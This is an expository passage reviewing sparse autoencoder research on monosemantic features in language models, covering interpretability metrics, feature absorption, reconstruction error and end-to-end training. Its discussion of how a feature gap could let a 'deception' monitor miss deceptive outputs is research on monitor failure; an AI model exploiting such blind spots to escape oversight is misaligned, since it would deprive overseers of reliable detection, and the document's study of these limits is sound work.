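Sort tests don't use the written label. A language model sees texts that strongly activate each of two features and has to assign a new text to the right feature. In *Interpretability Evals for Dictionary Learning*, Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly describe two tests of how well Anthropic's Claude can predict activations from information about a feature. One uses contrastive pairs, which are texts that differ in a chosen respect. They caution that their tests capture only one notion of interpretability. The Socrates and Los Angeles feature could easily pass a sort test if the examples shown included both kinds of text. Unrelated features are also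 easy to tell apart. Zhang and Wang's own test, DAME, is more demanding because the judge has to rank texts with low, medium and high activations.

Mencattini and colleagues doubt that auto-interpretability scores track polysemanticity. In theory, allowing an SAE more active features or more reconstruction error cannot raise the lowest polysemanticity it can achieve. They therefore compared pairs of SAEs for Google's Gemma model in which one SAE was at least as sparse and as accurate as the other, and better on one of the two. They expected that SAE to be more polysemantic. For Top-k SAEs, the auto-interpretability score contradicted this expectation in 89% of pairs, compared with 50% for a random measure. None of the nine measures they tested clearly passed. However, the theory concerns the best possible SAE under each limit, and trained SAEs may fall short of it. A better-trained SAE could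 be sparser, more accurate and less polysemantic than another, so a valid measure could fail this test.

Small differences in these scores deserve little weight. Chanin rescored the same SAEs with different random seeds in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found more noise than researchers had assumed. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with partly random weights or activation patterns scored 0.87, almost as high as the 0.90 for fully trained ones.

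### Labels that are too broad

Any test that uses labels can give a monosemantic unit a low score because its label is bad, or give a polysemantic unit a high score because the test is lenient. OpenAI published GPT-4's labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 and reported that they were worse than labels written by humans. It could raise the scores by asking GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples and then revise its labels.

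Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, found that automatic labels for SAE features tend to be too broad and to ignore polysemanticity, partly because of how inactive examples are chosen. If we label the "red 1960s car" feature "car" and test it on ten texts about red 1960s cars and ten random texts, the label will probably classify all twenty correctly. If the ten inactive texts are about other cars, it will classify only ten of the twenty correctly. Ma and colleagues searched for inactive sentences that closely resemble the active ones, and showed that this exposes biases in existing methods. They also improved the labels by dividing them into components and refining them step by step in a tree-shaped search. A label with several components can cover both Socrates and Los Angeles, but a feature that needs such a label is still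 not monosemantic.

Labels for abstract concepts are especially hard to check. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, examined features that researchers might label "reasoning" because they are more active on reasoning than on other text. They tested whether inserting tokens into text was enough to activate the features, and had a language model look for counterexamples. In the conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, they report that paraphrasing highly activating passages could suppress the features. Such a feature may respond to words that tend to accompany reasoning, which would make the label "reasoning" too broad.

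### Separating known concepts

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, avoid written labels by using texts or words that people have already sorted into k classes, such as world, sports, business and science news. For each unit, they estimate the distribution of its activations in each class and compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD):

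JSD = H(average of the k distributions) − average of the k values of H
score = √(JSD / log₂ k)

H is entropy in bits, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The score is 0 if the activations have the same distribution in every class and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. Suppose there are two classes, cars and boats, and a unit's activation is high for 75% of car texts and 25% of boat texts, and low for the rest. The average distribution is half high and half low, with an entropy of 1 bit. The distribution within each class has an entropy of 0.811 bits, so the score is √(1 − 0.811), about 0.43.

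Averaged over all units in a layer of Gemma-2-2B, the scores were:

| Classes | Model | SAE with 16,000 features | SAE with 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |

A version of DeepSeek-R1 gave similar results. Fereidouni and colleagues also compared the 80 units with the highest average activation for each part of speech. All four parts of speech shared about 38% of these units in the model and about 18% in the smaller SAE.

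This is good evidence that SAE features separate these classes better than the model's own coordinates do, but weaker evidence that the features are monosemantic. The "neurons" in this comparison are coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons, so low scores were to be expected. The scoring also favours sparse units. A unit active in only one class gets a score of 1, even if it was active on just a single text, whereas residual stream coordinates are active on almost every text.

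Separability also differs from monosemanticity. A unit whose activation is always 1 on world news, 2 on sports, 3 on business and 4 on science would get a perfect score of 1 while responding to all four. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this and suggest that such a unit may still count as monosemantic, but it does not under the definition used here. The score can also only detect mixtures of the classes in the dataset, so testing on news topics would not reveal that a science feature also responds to recipes.

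### Comparing the inputs that activate a unit

Two other scores measure how similar a unit's activating inputs are to one another, without requiring a list of concepts. Researchers have so far used them mainly on images.

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) introduced the MonoSemanticity score in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. A separate image encoder turns each image into a vector, and the cosine between two vectors gives the similarity of the two images. The method rescales a unit's activations to run from 0 to 1 and weights each pair of images by the product of its two activations. The score is the weighted average similarity across pairs. For example, two car images might have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to an image of a tomato. If the unit's activation is 1 for each car and 0.1 for the tomato, the score is (0.9 + 0.01 + 0.01)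 / 1.2, or about 0.77. If the tomato's activation rises to 1, the score falls to about 0.37.

Pach and colleagues tested the score on 71 people, who saw the top images for two units and chose the set that looked more focused on one thing. The majority agreed with the score 79% of the time overall, from 56% when the two scores were nearly equal to 94% when they were far apart. The researchers then applied the score to CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. Even when the SAE had no more features than the layer had coordinates, about 90% of the features scored higher than the original units.

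This comparison, too, favours sparse units. A feature that is inactive on an image has a rescaled activation of 0, but a coordinate that ranges from −20 to 20 has a rescaled activation of 0.5 when its activation is 0. Almost every pair of images therefore counts towards the coordinate's score, which pulls the score towards the similarity of random images even if the coordinate's top images are all cars. The score also favours narrow concepts. Red 1960s cars look more alike than cars in general, so a "red 1960s car" feature should score higher than a "car" neuron even if each responds only to its own concept.

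MonoSemanticity scores also depend on the image encoder. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found that the average similarity between images was 0.52 with CLIP and 0.07 with DINOv3, a vision model. CLIP therefore gave much higher scores, although the features were not necessarily more monosemantic.

Their Tversky score, named after the psychologist Amos Tversky, does without an encoder. It counts a feature as active on an image if its activation exceeds its average on the training data, and treats each image as the set of its active features. The similarity of two images is

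shared features / (shared features + α × features of the first only + β × features of the second only)

Filus and Pokuciński set α and β to 1. If two images share three active features and each has one that the other lacks, their similarity is 3/5. A feature's score is the average similarity over up to 1,000 pairs of images on which it is active. The idea is that a feature for bird wings is usually active alongside features for beaks and feathers, while the features active alongside a polysemantic feature vary more from image to image.

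The Tversky and MonoSemanticity scores of individual features mostly correlated above 0.75 for SAEs trained on DINOv3, but correlations were as low as 0.22 for CLIP. The Tversky score has a similar bias towards narrow concepts, so a feature for "red" would score lower because it is active in many different settings. The score also depends on the rest of the dictionary, because adding duplicate features would make images look more alike. Its threshold excludes some weak activations, but a rare feature's threshold will be close to zero if the average used to set it includes images on which the feature is inactive.

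### When a unit activates and what it does next

All these scores for real models depend only on when a unit activates. An SAE's decoder doesn't affect when its features activate, so we could replace every decoder column with random numbers without changing any of the scores.

Monosemantic activations and precise effects seem to go together on average. Across models, SAEs and datasets, Fereidouni and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between their separability score and how selectively a concept could be removed by partial suppression. But a feature's activations can be a poor guide to its effect. Zhang and Wang describe two features in an SAE for the small model Pythia-160M. One was active on "the" and the other mainly on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, they were active 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together, so a score based on activations would treat them as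 separate concepts. Yet adding each feature's decoder direction to the model's activations raised the logit of the token "aim", by 0.56 and 0.61 on average, and the two features' effects on the output were nearly parallel.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL correctly described when the neurons activate and what they cause. Even the most confident labels had high error rates, and interventions on the neurons gave little or no evidence that they played the causal role the labels implied.

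## The argument that cleaner features give more faithful explanations

Researchers had a serious argument for expecting monosemantic units to lead to faithful explanations, even though a unit's activations can predict its effects poorly.

### The argument

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues gave an early version of the argument while studying InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections that can't be considered individually. Olah and colleagues hoped to "unfold" such neurons into pure features. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* says that single neurons in language models likewise have no consistent relationship to the network's behaviour, because their activation can mean different things in different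 contexts. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that a unit needs a consistent meaning because its interpretation is otherwise ambiguous.

In its strongest form, the argument has four steps:

1. An explanation names units as causes, as in "the model answered 'road' because this unit was active".
2. If the unit responds to several concepts, naming it does not tell us which concept did the work.
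3. We could describe everything the unit responds to, along with all the other units that offset it, but the explanation would be too long to read. We could instead name one concept, but the explanation would be false for some inputs.
4. If each unit has one meaning, an explanation can be both short and true.

InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to both cats and the fronts of cars. Suppose a simpler network has one neuron with an activation of 1 on photos of either cats or cars, and a second with an activation of 1 on photos of cats only. The network's score for "road" is the first activation minus the second, so it is 1 − 0 = 1 for a photo of a car and 1 − 1 = 0 for a photo of a cat. Someone who looked only at the first neuron would wrongly conclude that cats make the network favour "road". An explanation that includes both neurons is correct, but one in terms of concepts is simpler: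 cars add 1 and cats add nothing. In a real layer, thousands of neurons may offset one another in this way.

The space of a layer's possible states grows exponentially with the layer's width, and Bricken and colleagues see no way to understand such a space except by splitting it into independent parts that people can understand separately. Even if the 512 neurons in their small model could only be on or off, they would have 2⁵¹² combinations, or about 10¹⁵⁴.

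### What the argument assumes

Monosemantic features make short, true explanations possible, but an explanation built from them is faithful only if four further premises hold:

1. Together, the features cover what the model uses.
2. The features reflect the model and not the procedure that trained the SAE or transcoder.
3. Each feature has the effect its label suggests.
4. The links between features match the model's own steps.

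Bricken and colleagues wrote that decomposing a layer into features is useful if people can interpret when each feature is active and what effects it has, if those two interpretations agree, and if the features explain a significant part of what the layer does. They took no position on whether models are really composed of features or features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", although finding similar features in different models made them think that features have some existence beyond a single model.

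**Coverage.** An SAE leaves part of each activation in its reconstruction error, which may contain the cause of an output. In the earlier colour example, the SAE represented red with faint green as red alone. If a later layer responded to the green, an explanation that named the red feature would be wrong, however monosemantic that feature was. We could refute this premise for a given behaviour by showing that the behaviour disappears when we replace the activations with their reconstructions.

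*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which describe statistical patterns in them, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. Suppose a model receives two numbers that always lie on a complicated curve when plotted against each other, but processes them independently. The curve is visible in the activations, and a researcher could easily mistake it for something the model had learned.

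The essay also describes a layer in which ten neurons together approximate x². Later layers use only one weighted sum of the ten activations, and the other directions are by-products. An SAE trained on these activations has no information about which direction matters, so it will probably miss x² and may find other directions that look meaningful.

The sparsity penalty also produces features that have clear labels but are not variables the model uses. Suppose a model stores colour and shape separately, in perpendicular directions, and sees red and blue squares and circles. A single "blue square" feature has a lower penalty than separate features for "blue" and "square", just as it would if the two concepts always occurred together. An SAE with enough features for all four combinations will therefore learn the combinations instead. Evidence against the premise that clearly labelled features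 are variables the model uses would include finding the same features in a network with random weights, or different ones after retraining the SAE with another random seed.

Labels usually come from the inputs that activate a feature, but explanations use them to describe what the feature does, so a label needs to match the feature's effects. A feature might be active on all French text and have no influence on the next word. The explanation "The model wrote 'bonjour' because the French feature was active" would then be false, and we could show this by setting the feature to zero and finding "bonjour" just as likely.

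Olah and colleagues gave broader evidence for their claim that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. They examined the images that activated the neurons, generated new ones, and rotated curves to see when each neuron stopped responding. They also used the weights to trace how earlier neurons build the curve detectors and how later neurons use them. Finally, they set weights by hand to build their own curve detectors, which behaved much like the originals.

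**Links that match the model's steps.** An explanation with several steps also makes claims about how one feature affects the next. Researchers often estimate these links from derivatives. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the usual approximation for the change in an output y when the feature activations z₁, z₂, … change:

Δy ≈ (∂y/∂z₁)Δz₁ + (∂y/∂z₂)Δz₂ + …

This approximation is reliable only for small changes. Suppose y = ReLU(z − 1) and z = 3, so y = 2 and the derivative is 1. The approximation predicts that setting z to zero will lower y by 3, but y falls by only 2. Zhao therefore treats a graph of features as a hypothesis about the computation, which researchers should check by patching or ablation. A link fails the check if we change the earlier feature and the later one does not respond as predicted.

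The premises can hold for one behaviour and fail for another. The strong feature hypothesis is the much stronger view that features are directions with specific functions in the model and that every mechanism can be usefully broken down into them. In the discussion of *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, one participant sees this strength as a virtue because evidence could count against the hypothesis, such as a mechanism that is hard to describe in terms of features. The participant also says that researchers have often left the hypothesis too vague to disprove.

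### Faithful explanations without monosemantic units

A complete list of a model's weights, like a full record of its calculations, is as faithful as an explanation can be, even if every neuron is polysemantic. But nobody could read it. The explanation of "road" in terms of two neurons was also faithful, and it was readable only because the network was tiny.

*DUNE* (2026) reports a similar contrast, although it uses "faithfulness" to mean how closely reconstructed activations match the originals, which is a form of coverage. The activations of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, trivially score 100% on this measure, but they score lower than three published SAEs on all four of the paper's measures of monosemanticity. Among those SAEs, the more monosemantic ones reconstruct the activations less accurately.

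### A clean "giraffe" feature in a model that does not use one

The converse also fails. In a thought experiment from an online discussion of SAEs, a model draws whatever animal a user requests. Its early layers turn the request into a few numbers, and its later layers draw an animal from those numbers without using the concept of a giraffe. Suppose there are three numbers and three animals:

| Animal | Neck | Spots | Size | Sum | Length of the vector |
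|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giraffe | 6 | 6 | 7 | 19 | 11 |
| Leopard | 2 | 6 | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| Horse | 3 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 5 |

An SAE trained on these activations could learn one feature each for neck, spots and size. The penalty for a giraffe would then be 19λ. It could instead learn one feature for each animal, with a direction of length 1 along that animal's vector. The giraffe feature would be active only on giraffes, with an activation of 11, so the penalty would be 11λ. Both dictionaries have three features and can reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty for all three animals, so training favours it.

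These features suggest that the model identifies the animal and then draws that animal. We can test this explanation by changing the activations while the model draws a giraffe:

| Change | Result in the model (neck, spots, size) | Prediction from the features |
|---|---|---|
| None | (6, 6, 7) | (6, 6, 7) |
| Copy in all three numbers from a leopard | (2, 6, 3) | (2, 6, 3) |
| Copy in all three numbers from a horse | (3, 0, 4) | (3, 0, 4) |
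| Copy in only the neck from a horse | (3, 6, 7) | (6, 6, 7) |

In the last test, the model draws a large, spotted animal with a short neck. The explanation cannot account for this animal. Weakening the giraffe feature would reduce the neck, spots and size together. Mixing animals would not work either, because the only combination that gives (3, 6, 7) is three leopards plus three horses minus two giraffes, and feature activations cannot be negative.

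The features cover the activations completely, and swapping one animal feature for another has the effect the labels suggest. But the explanation fails because the features reflect the sparsity penalty and the animals in the data, and because the model does not take the supposed step from "giraffe" to "long neck". A researcher who only swapped whole animals would not discover this.

Language models may be less prone to this problem than the drawing model. They perform a huge number of tasks, only a few of which are relevant to any one input, and a dictionary needs features for all of them. If a model described 1,000 animals with 50 variables, an SAE might learn the 50 variables and use the other 950 features for something else. On this reasoning, the problem should be worst in dictionaries with more features than they need.

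A model could also use both kinds of variable. One circuit might respond to the whole giraffe pattern to recall that giraffes live in Africa, while another might use only the neck length to draw. A dictionary of animals would make the first circuit look simple and the second complicated, and a dictionary of attributes would do the reverse. If a dictionary included both sets of features at full strength, they would add up to (12, 12, 14), which is twice the giraffe's vector. Halving their activations would correct the sum, but the features would no longer have the values that the circuits use.

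### Was monosemanticity ever meant to guarantee faithfulness?

Defenders of the programme can reply that monosemantic features were meant to make explanations checkable. Bricken and colleagues called decomposition "just the beginning" and a foothold for studying circuits. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) likewise described work on resolving superposition as a foundation for later research. The giraffe example partly supports this reply, because the explanation was wrong but clear enough for us to think of a test that refuted it. That would have been much harder with a list of contributions from thousands of polysemantic neurons.

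Still, Bricken and colleagues expected a good decomposition to provide more than checkable hypotheses. They expected it to let researchers demonstrate that a network was using a particular property of the data to produce a particular output. This claim about faithfulness was conditional on the features' effects and coverage as well as on interpretable activations. If we accept the reply, a high monosemanticity score justifies testing an explanation but gives little reason to believe it.

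A different defence limits the problem to models of computation. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note whose claims Olah offers with low confidence, argues that SAEs model what activations contain. If the features are monosemantic and account for the activations, they may be awkward for describing the computation, but "you won't be misled". Transcoders model the computation itself, so they can have monosemantic features and low error while reaching the same outputs by a different mechanism, which may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Olah thinks awkward features make the explanation less simple, but considers a wrong mechanism the more serious problem.

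Whether this defence works for the "giraffe" feature depends on what its label means. The activations do contain enough information to identify a giraffe, but the model does not use the concept of a giraffe to draw, and nothing in the SAE's training distinguishes these two claims. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* warns that confusing them matters even for people who only want to monitor a model, because features without a clean causal relationship to its computations might mislead them. Olah's position is safe as long as researchers use SAE features only to describe what activations contain. If they cite a feature as the cause of an output, they are making a claim about computation and need all four premises.

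## The trade-off between clean features and full coverage

An explanation built from features is faithful only if the features cover what the model uses. Researchers measure coverage by how closely an SAE's reconstruction matches the original activation and by how well the model performs when the reconstruction replaces that activation.

### The error term

Any activation x is the sum of its reconstruction and an error term e:

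x = x̂ + e

In the colour example, the error term for red with faint green is (0, 0.17). Suppose a later layer sets the logit of "leaf" to 10 times the second entry. The logit is then 1.7, all of it from the error term, so an explanation that lists only features cannot account for it. Researchers can add the error term back, as Marks and colleagues do in their circuits, and the model then behaves exactly as before, but part of the explanation has no label.

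The usual score for coverage compares the model's original loss, its loss with the reconstruction in place of the activation, and its loss with the activation set to zero.

score = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

This score overstates the quality of a reconstruction because setting a whole activation to zero does so much damage. If the original loss is 2, and zeros raise it to 12 while the reconstruction raises it to 2.2, then the score is (12 − 2.2)/(12 − 2), or 98%. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), from OpenAI, reports that an SAE with 16 million features scored 98.2% on GPT-4, but that with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4's loss was that of a model trained with only 10% of the compute used for GPT-4.

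Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derive a statistical guarantee instead. They bound the original model's loss by adding up

- the loss with the reconstruction, using only features from a fixed pool;
- the average change in loss that the reconstruction causes;
- a penalty for inputs that need features from outside the pool.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call the bound informative if it is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, and they obtained informative bounds for GPT-2 small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. This standard is lenient, because with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, uniform guessing gives a loss of 15.6 bits per token, far higher than that of any usable model. We learn more from comparing layers. In Llama-3-8B, later layers had tighter bounds, because the reconstructions were closer and the rest of the model amplified their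 errors less. GPT-2 small showed little difference between layers. These results concern behavioural faithfulness, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal explicitly leave aside whether the features are interpretable.

### What the error contains

An explanation could perhaps leave out the error if it were random noise. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, tested this on GPT-2 small by comparing each reconstruction with a random point at the same distance from the original activation. He measured the change in the model's predictions with KL divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ. The reconstructions changed the predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did.

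Later work weakened the case for calling these errors pathological. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports that follow-ups by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim replaced the random direction with the difference between two randomly chosen activations, and the gap disappeared. A likely reason is that activations hardly vary in most random directions, so the model is insensitive to changes in those directions. SAE errors may therefore be no worse than other realistic changes of the same size. If so, they still matter for coverage, because they lie in directions that affect the output.

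Engels and colleagues also looked for a matrix B such that Bx predicts e, where x is an activation in a Gemma 2 or Llama 3.1 model and e is the SAE's error. If activations had two entries and the SAE had no feature for the second, the error would always be (0, x₂), which a matrix can predict perfectly. We would therefore expect a linearly predictable error if the SAE were missing some features. They could predict about half of the error vector with a matrix, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% between SAEs. They could also predict most of the variation in the error's size.

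The rest of the error, called nonlinear error, is more troubling. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, it stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features per token stayed the same. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same passages as smaller ones. If the trend continues, widening the dictionary will not remove this part of the error.

Engels and colleagues suggest that nonlinear error does not consist mainly of features still to be learned, and that the SAE may introduce some of it. When they trained new SAEs on each part of the error, the one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest. Nonlinear error still affects the model's performance, since both parts raised the loss roughly in proportion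 to their size. A stronger encoder hardly reduced nonlinear error. Allowing more features to be active did reduce it, but made explanations longer.

Some of what a model represents may not suit sparse, monosemantic features. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied dense features, defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens. They removed these features' directions from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense features, so the original ones reflected something in the activations rather than just a by-product of training. Some dense features tracked a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, which is relevant to nearly every token.

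Other dense features seemed to change their meaning with the context. One pair of opposite features distinguished casino facts from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model with pairs like this and had a language model judge which feature's examples the new text resembled more. The judge was unsure in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53–80% when they came from other texts. They caution that such features could instead stand for something general that is hard to describe. But if the meanings do change, a dictionary must either include features that are not monosemantic or lose coverage by omitting these directions.

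### Are the largest features monosemantic?

An SAE can have good average scores even if the few features that account for most of its activity are poor. Zhang and Wang tested for this in over 600 SAEs from seven families. They start from five criteria for a good dictionary:

- each feature stands for one concept (monosemanticity);
- no two features stand for the same concept;
- the features include every concept (coverage);
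- no features are dead;
- only a few features are active on any one input.

The first four criteria describe a one-to-one match between features and concepts, which requires a dictionary of the right size. A dictionary with too few features must omit or combine concepts, and one with too many must contain dead or duplicate features. The last criterion exists because nobody could follow an explanation with a thousand terms, even if every term were clear.

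Their test of monosemanticity, DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation), gives separate results for features of different dominance. A feature's dominance on a token is its share of the total feature activation. If three features have activations of 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 60%, 30% and 10%. The test has four steps:

1. Average each feature's dominance over many tokens, rank the features, divide them into quarters, and sample 20 from each quarter.
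2. Show a language model the 20 passages that activate a feature most strongly, and have it write a label of at most 15 words.
3. Sort other passages into groups with high, medium and low activation.
4. Show a judge model the label and one passage from each group, without the activations, and ask it to rank the three. Repeat this 20 times.

The score is the proportion of rankings that are entirely correct. Guessing would give one in six, or about 17%.

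Features in the most dominant quarter scored 61.8% on average, and the rest scored 64.1%. The most dominant quarter did worse in 65.2% of the SAEs. The results by architecture were:

| Architecture | Most dominant quarter | Least dominant quarter | Most dominant quarter minus the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | 69.9% | −5.9 |
| Top-k | 59.2% | 64.6% | −5.1 |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | 66.5% | −4.0 |
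| P-anneal | 67.1% | 72.3% | −3.2 |
| Standard ReLU | 60.5% | 62.1% | −1.1 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | 58.0% | +1.1 |
| Gated | 60.8% | 60.6% | +1.7 |

(BatchTopK limits the number of active features across a batch of inputs, Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and P-anneal changes the sparsity penalty during training.)

Gated and JumpReLU SAEs were the exceptions, with no statistically significant difference. Zhang and Wang suspect this is because their default settings left these SAEs with many active features per input. Tests on synthetic data with 128 known concepts, where they could control sparsity and did not need a language model as judge, give this some support. The most dominant quarter was significantly less monosemantic in 71 of 105 SAEs, including all 15 JumpReLU SAEs but only 3 of the 15 gated ones. The explanation therefore looks good for JumpReLU SAEs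 but doubtful for gated ones.

The deficit persisted when Zhang and Wang asked for longer labels, compared features that were active equally often, and used other models to write and judge the labels. However, it averaged only 2.3 points, and about a third of the SAEs did not have it. The deficit matters because activity is concentrated. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active features accounted for 7.8% of the activation on an input, even though the dictionaries have thousands of features.

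Dominance measures only the size of activations, although Zhang and Wang describe dominant features as those that contribute most to the model's computation. Some of the dense features that Sun and colleagues found lie in directions with little direct effect on the next token. Ablating a few of these changed how confident the model was, but ablating others had a negligible effect. A feature with large activations can therefore be unimportant, and we would need ablations to know how often unclear dominant features make an explanation wrong.

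### Coverage against monosemanticity

In an appendix, Zhang and Wang directly compared coverage and monosemanticity in 246 SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B from SAEBench, a collection of SAEs and tests. They measured coverage with the loss score described above and monosemanticity with an auto-interpretability score. The rank correlation between the two was −0.66 overall and −0.88 for SAEs with about 4,000 features.

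Among these SAEs, the ones that preserved more of the model's performance usually had features that were harder to label, especially when the dictionary was small, so anyone choosing an SAE from this collection faces a trade-off. SAEBench trained each kind of SAE at six levels of sparsity, and sparsity probably affects both scores. With fewer active features, an SAE preserves less of the activation, but each feature responds to a narrower range of text and is easier to describe. These results don't show that monosemantic features cause low coverage, or that no SAE could do well on both.

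An invented example shows how such a correlation can coexist with progress:

| Training method | Active features per token | Coverage | Label score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 90% | 85% |
| A | 100 | 97% | 75% |
| B | 20 | 95% | 85% |
| B | 100 | 99% | 75% |

Coverage and label scores are negatively correlated here, but switching from A to B improves coverage without making the features any harder to label.

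The correlation also shares the weaknesses of auto-interpretability scores, and it does not measure faithfulness. The same appendix reports more direct evidence on faithfulness from a test called RAVEL. It measures whether changing selected features can alter one fact about an entity, such as a city's location, while preserving others, such as the language spoken there. RAVEL scores had a correlation of 0.97 with coverage, but they correlated negatively with a combined score for monosemanticity and lack of duplicates at every dictionary size. Changing an SAE's features cannot alter information that those features do not carry, so clean features are of little use in this test without coverage.

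### Absorption and sharding

High coverage is not enough either. A dictionary can reconstruct activations perfectly while dividing them among its features in a misleading way.

Feature splitting, in which one general feature becomes several narrower ones, is often harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found separate features for words that start with a capital "L" and a lowercase "l". Anyone who finds both features can still tell when a word starts with L.

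Absorption is worse because the general feature remains but has unexpected gaps. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, one feature was active on most words that start with S, but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction was only slightly aligned with the "starts with S" direction, but it activated about five times as strongly as the general feature usually did, so it supplied a similar amount of information that the word starts with S.

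Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by asking the model for the first letter of "short". Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the answer. After they removed the "starts with S" direction from that feature, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the S information inside a feature that seemed to represent only one word.

The sparsity penalty causes this. As with two concepts that always occur together, one combined feature for "short" and "starts with S" has a lower penalty than two separate features and reconstructs the word just as well. Training therefore favours the combined feature, and the general "starts with S" feature does not activate on "short".

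One explanation of how a model identifies words that start with S is that a "starts with S" feature is active. This explanation is correct for most S words, and the feature's strongest activations all fit the label. But the feature is inactive on "short", so the explanation wrongly implies that the model cannot identify that word's first letter, and this mistake does not show up in the error term. A similar gap in a feature labelled "deception" could lead a monitor to miss some deceptive outputs.

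Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, so the changes that make features narrower also make this problem worse. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where a single feature takes over completely. They also counted only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has moved the spelling information to a later token.

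Zhang and Wang describe a different problem, feature sharding, in which several features write nearly the same direction but are active in different contexts. An SAE might have one feature for colour in legal text and another for colour in recipes, even though the model has a single colour variable. The label "colour in legal text" would accurately describe when the first feature is active, but an explanation that cites it would suggest that the model treats colour in legal text specially. A researcher who ablated this feature to remove colour would also leave colour in recipes intact.

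A real example is the pair of features for "the" and for possessives such as "whose", which had similar effects on the output. Their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, but their encoder directions had one of only 0.21. In a wider sample of feature pairs with similar decoder directions, 21.5% were active at largely separate positions, as sharding would predict. In another 15.3%, one feature's positions fell mostly within the other's, which is compatible with absorption.

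Pairs of features with similar directions were also more common among dominant features. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter belonged to 1.64 times as many such pairs as the average active feature. Still, similar directions and separate contexts do not prove that the model has only one variable. The model could detect definite articles and possessives separately and then use both for the same purpose, and two features would then be the correct description.

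### SAEs trained to preserve the model's output

The strongest evidence that the trade-off is not fixed comes from changing what SAEs learn to preserve. A standard SAE minimises the error in the activation, whether or not the model uses the part it gets wrong. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, instead put the reconstruction into the model, ran the remaining layers, and compared the output with the original:

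L = KL(output with reconstruction, original output) + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

Only the SAE's weights change during training. With the same number of active features, these end-to-end SAEs raised the loss of GPT-2 small by less than 45% as much as standard ones did. When Braun and colleagues matched SAEs for the increase in loss, the end-to-end ones needed fewer features:

| SAE at layer 6 of GPT-2 small | Active features per token | Live features | Increase in loss |
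|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, also matching later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

With plain end-to-end training, the output was similar, but the activations in the layers after the SAE were much further from the originals than with a standard SAE. The model may therefore have reached that output through different computations, in which case the explanation would be faithful to its behaviour but wrong about its mechanism. Training with different random seeds also produced quite different features.

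The last row of the table shows a variant designed to prevent this by adding a term to the training loss for the reconstruction error in all later layers. It kept most of the gain, while its errors in later layers were close to those of a standard SAE and its features were consistent between seeds. Its auto-interpretability scores were no different from those of standard SAEs with a similar number of active features. Compared with standard SAEs that increased the language model's loss by a similar amount, its scores were higher in two of the three layers tested and no different in the third.

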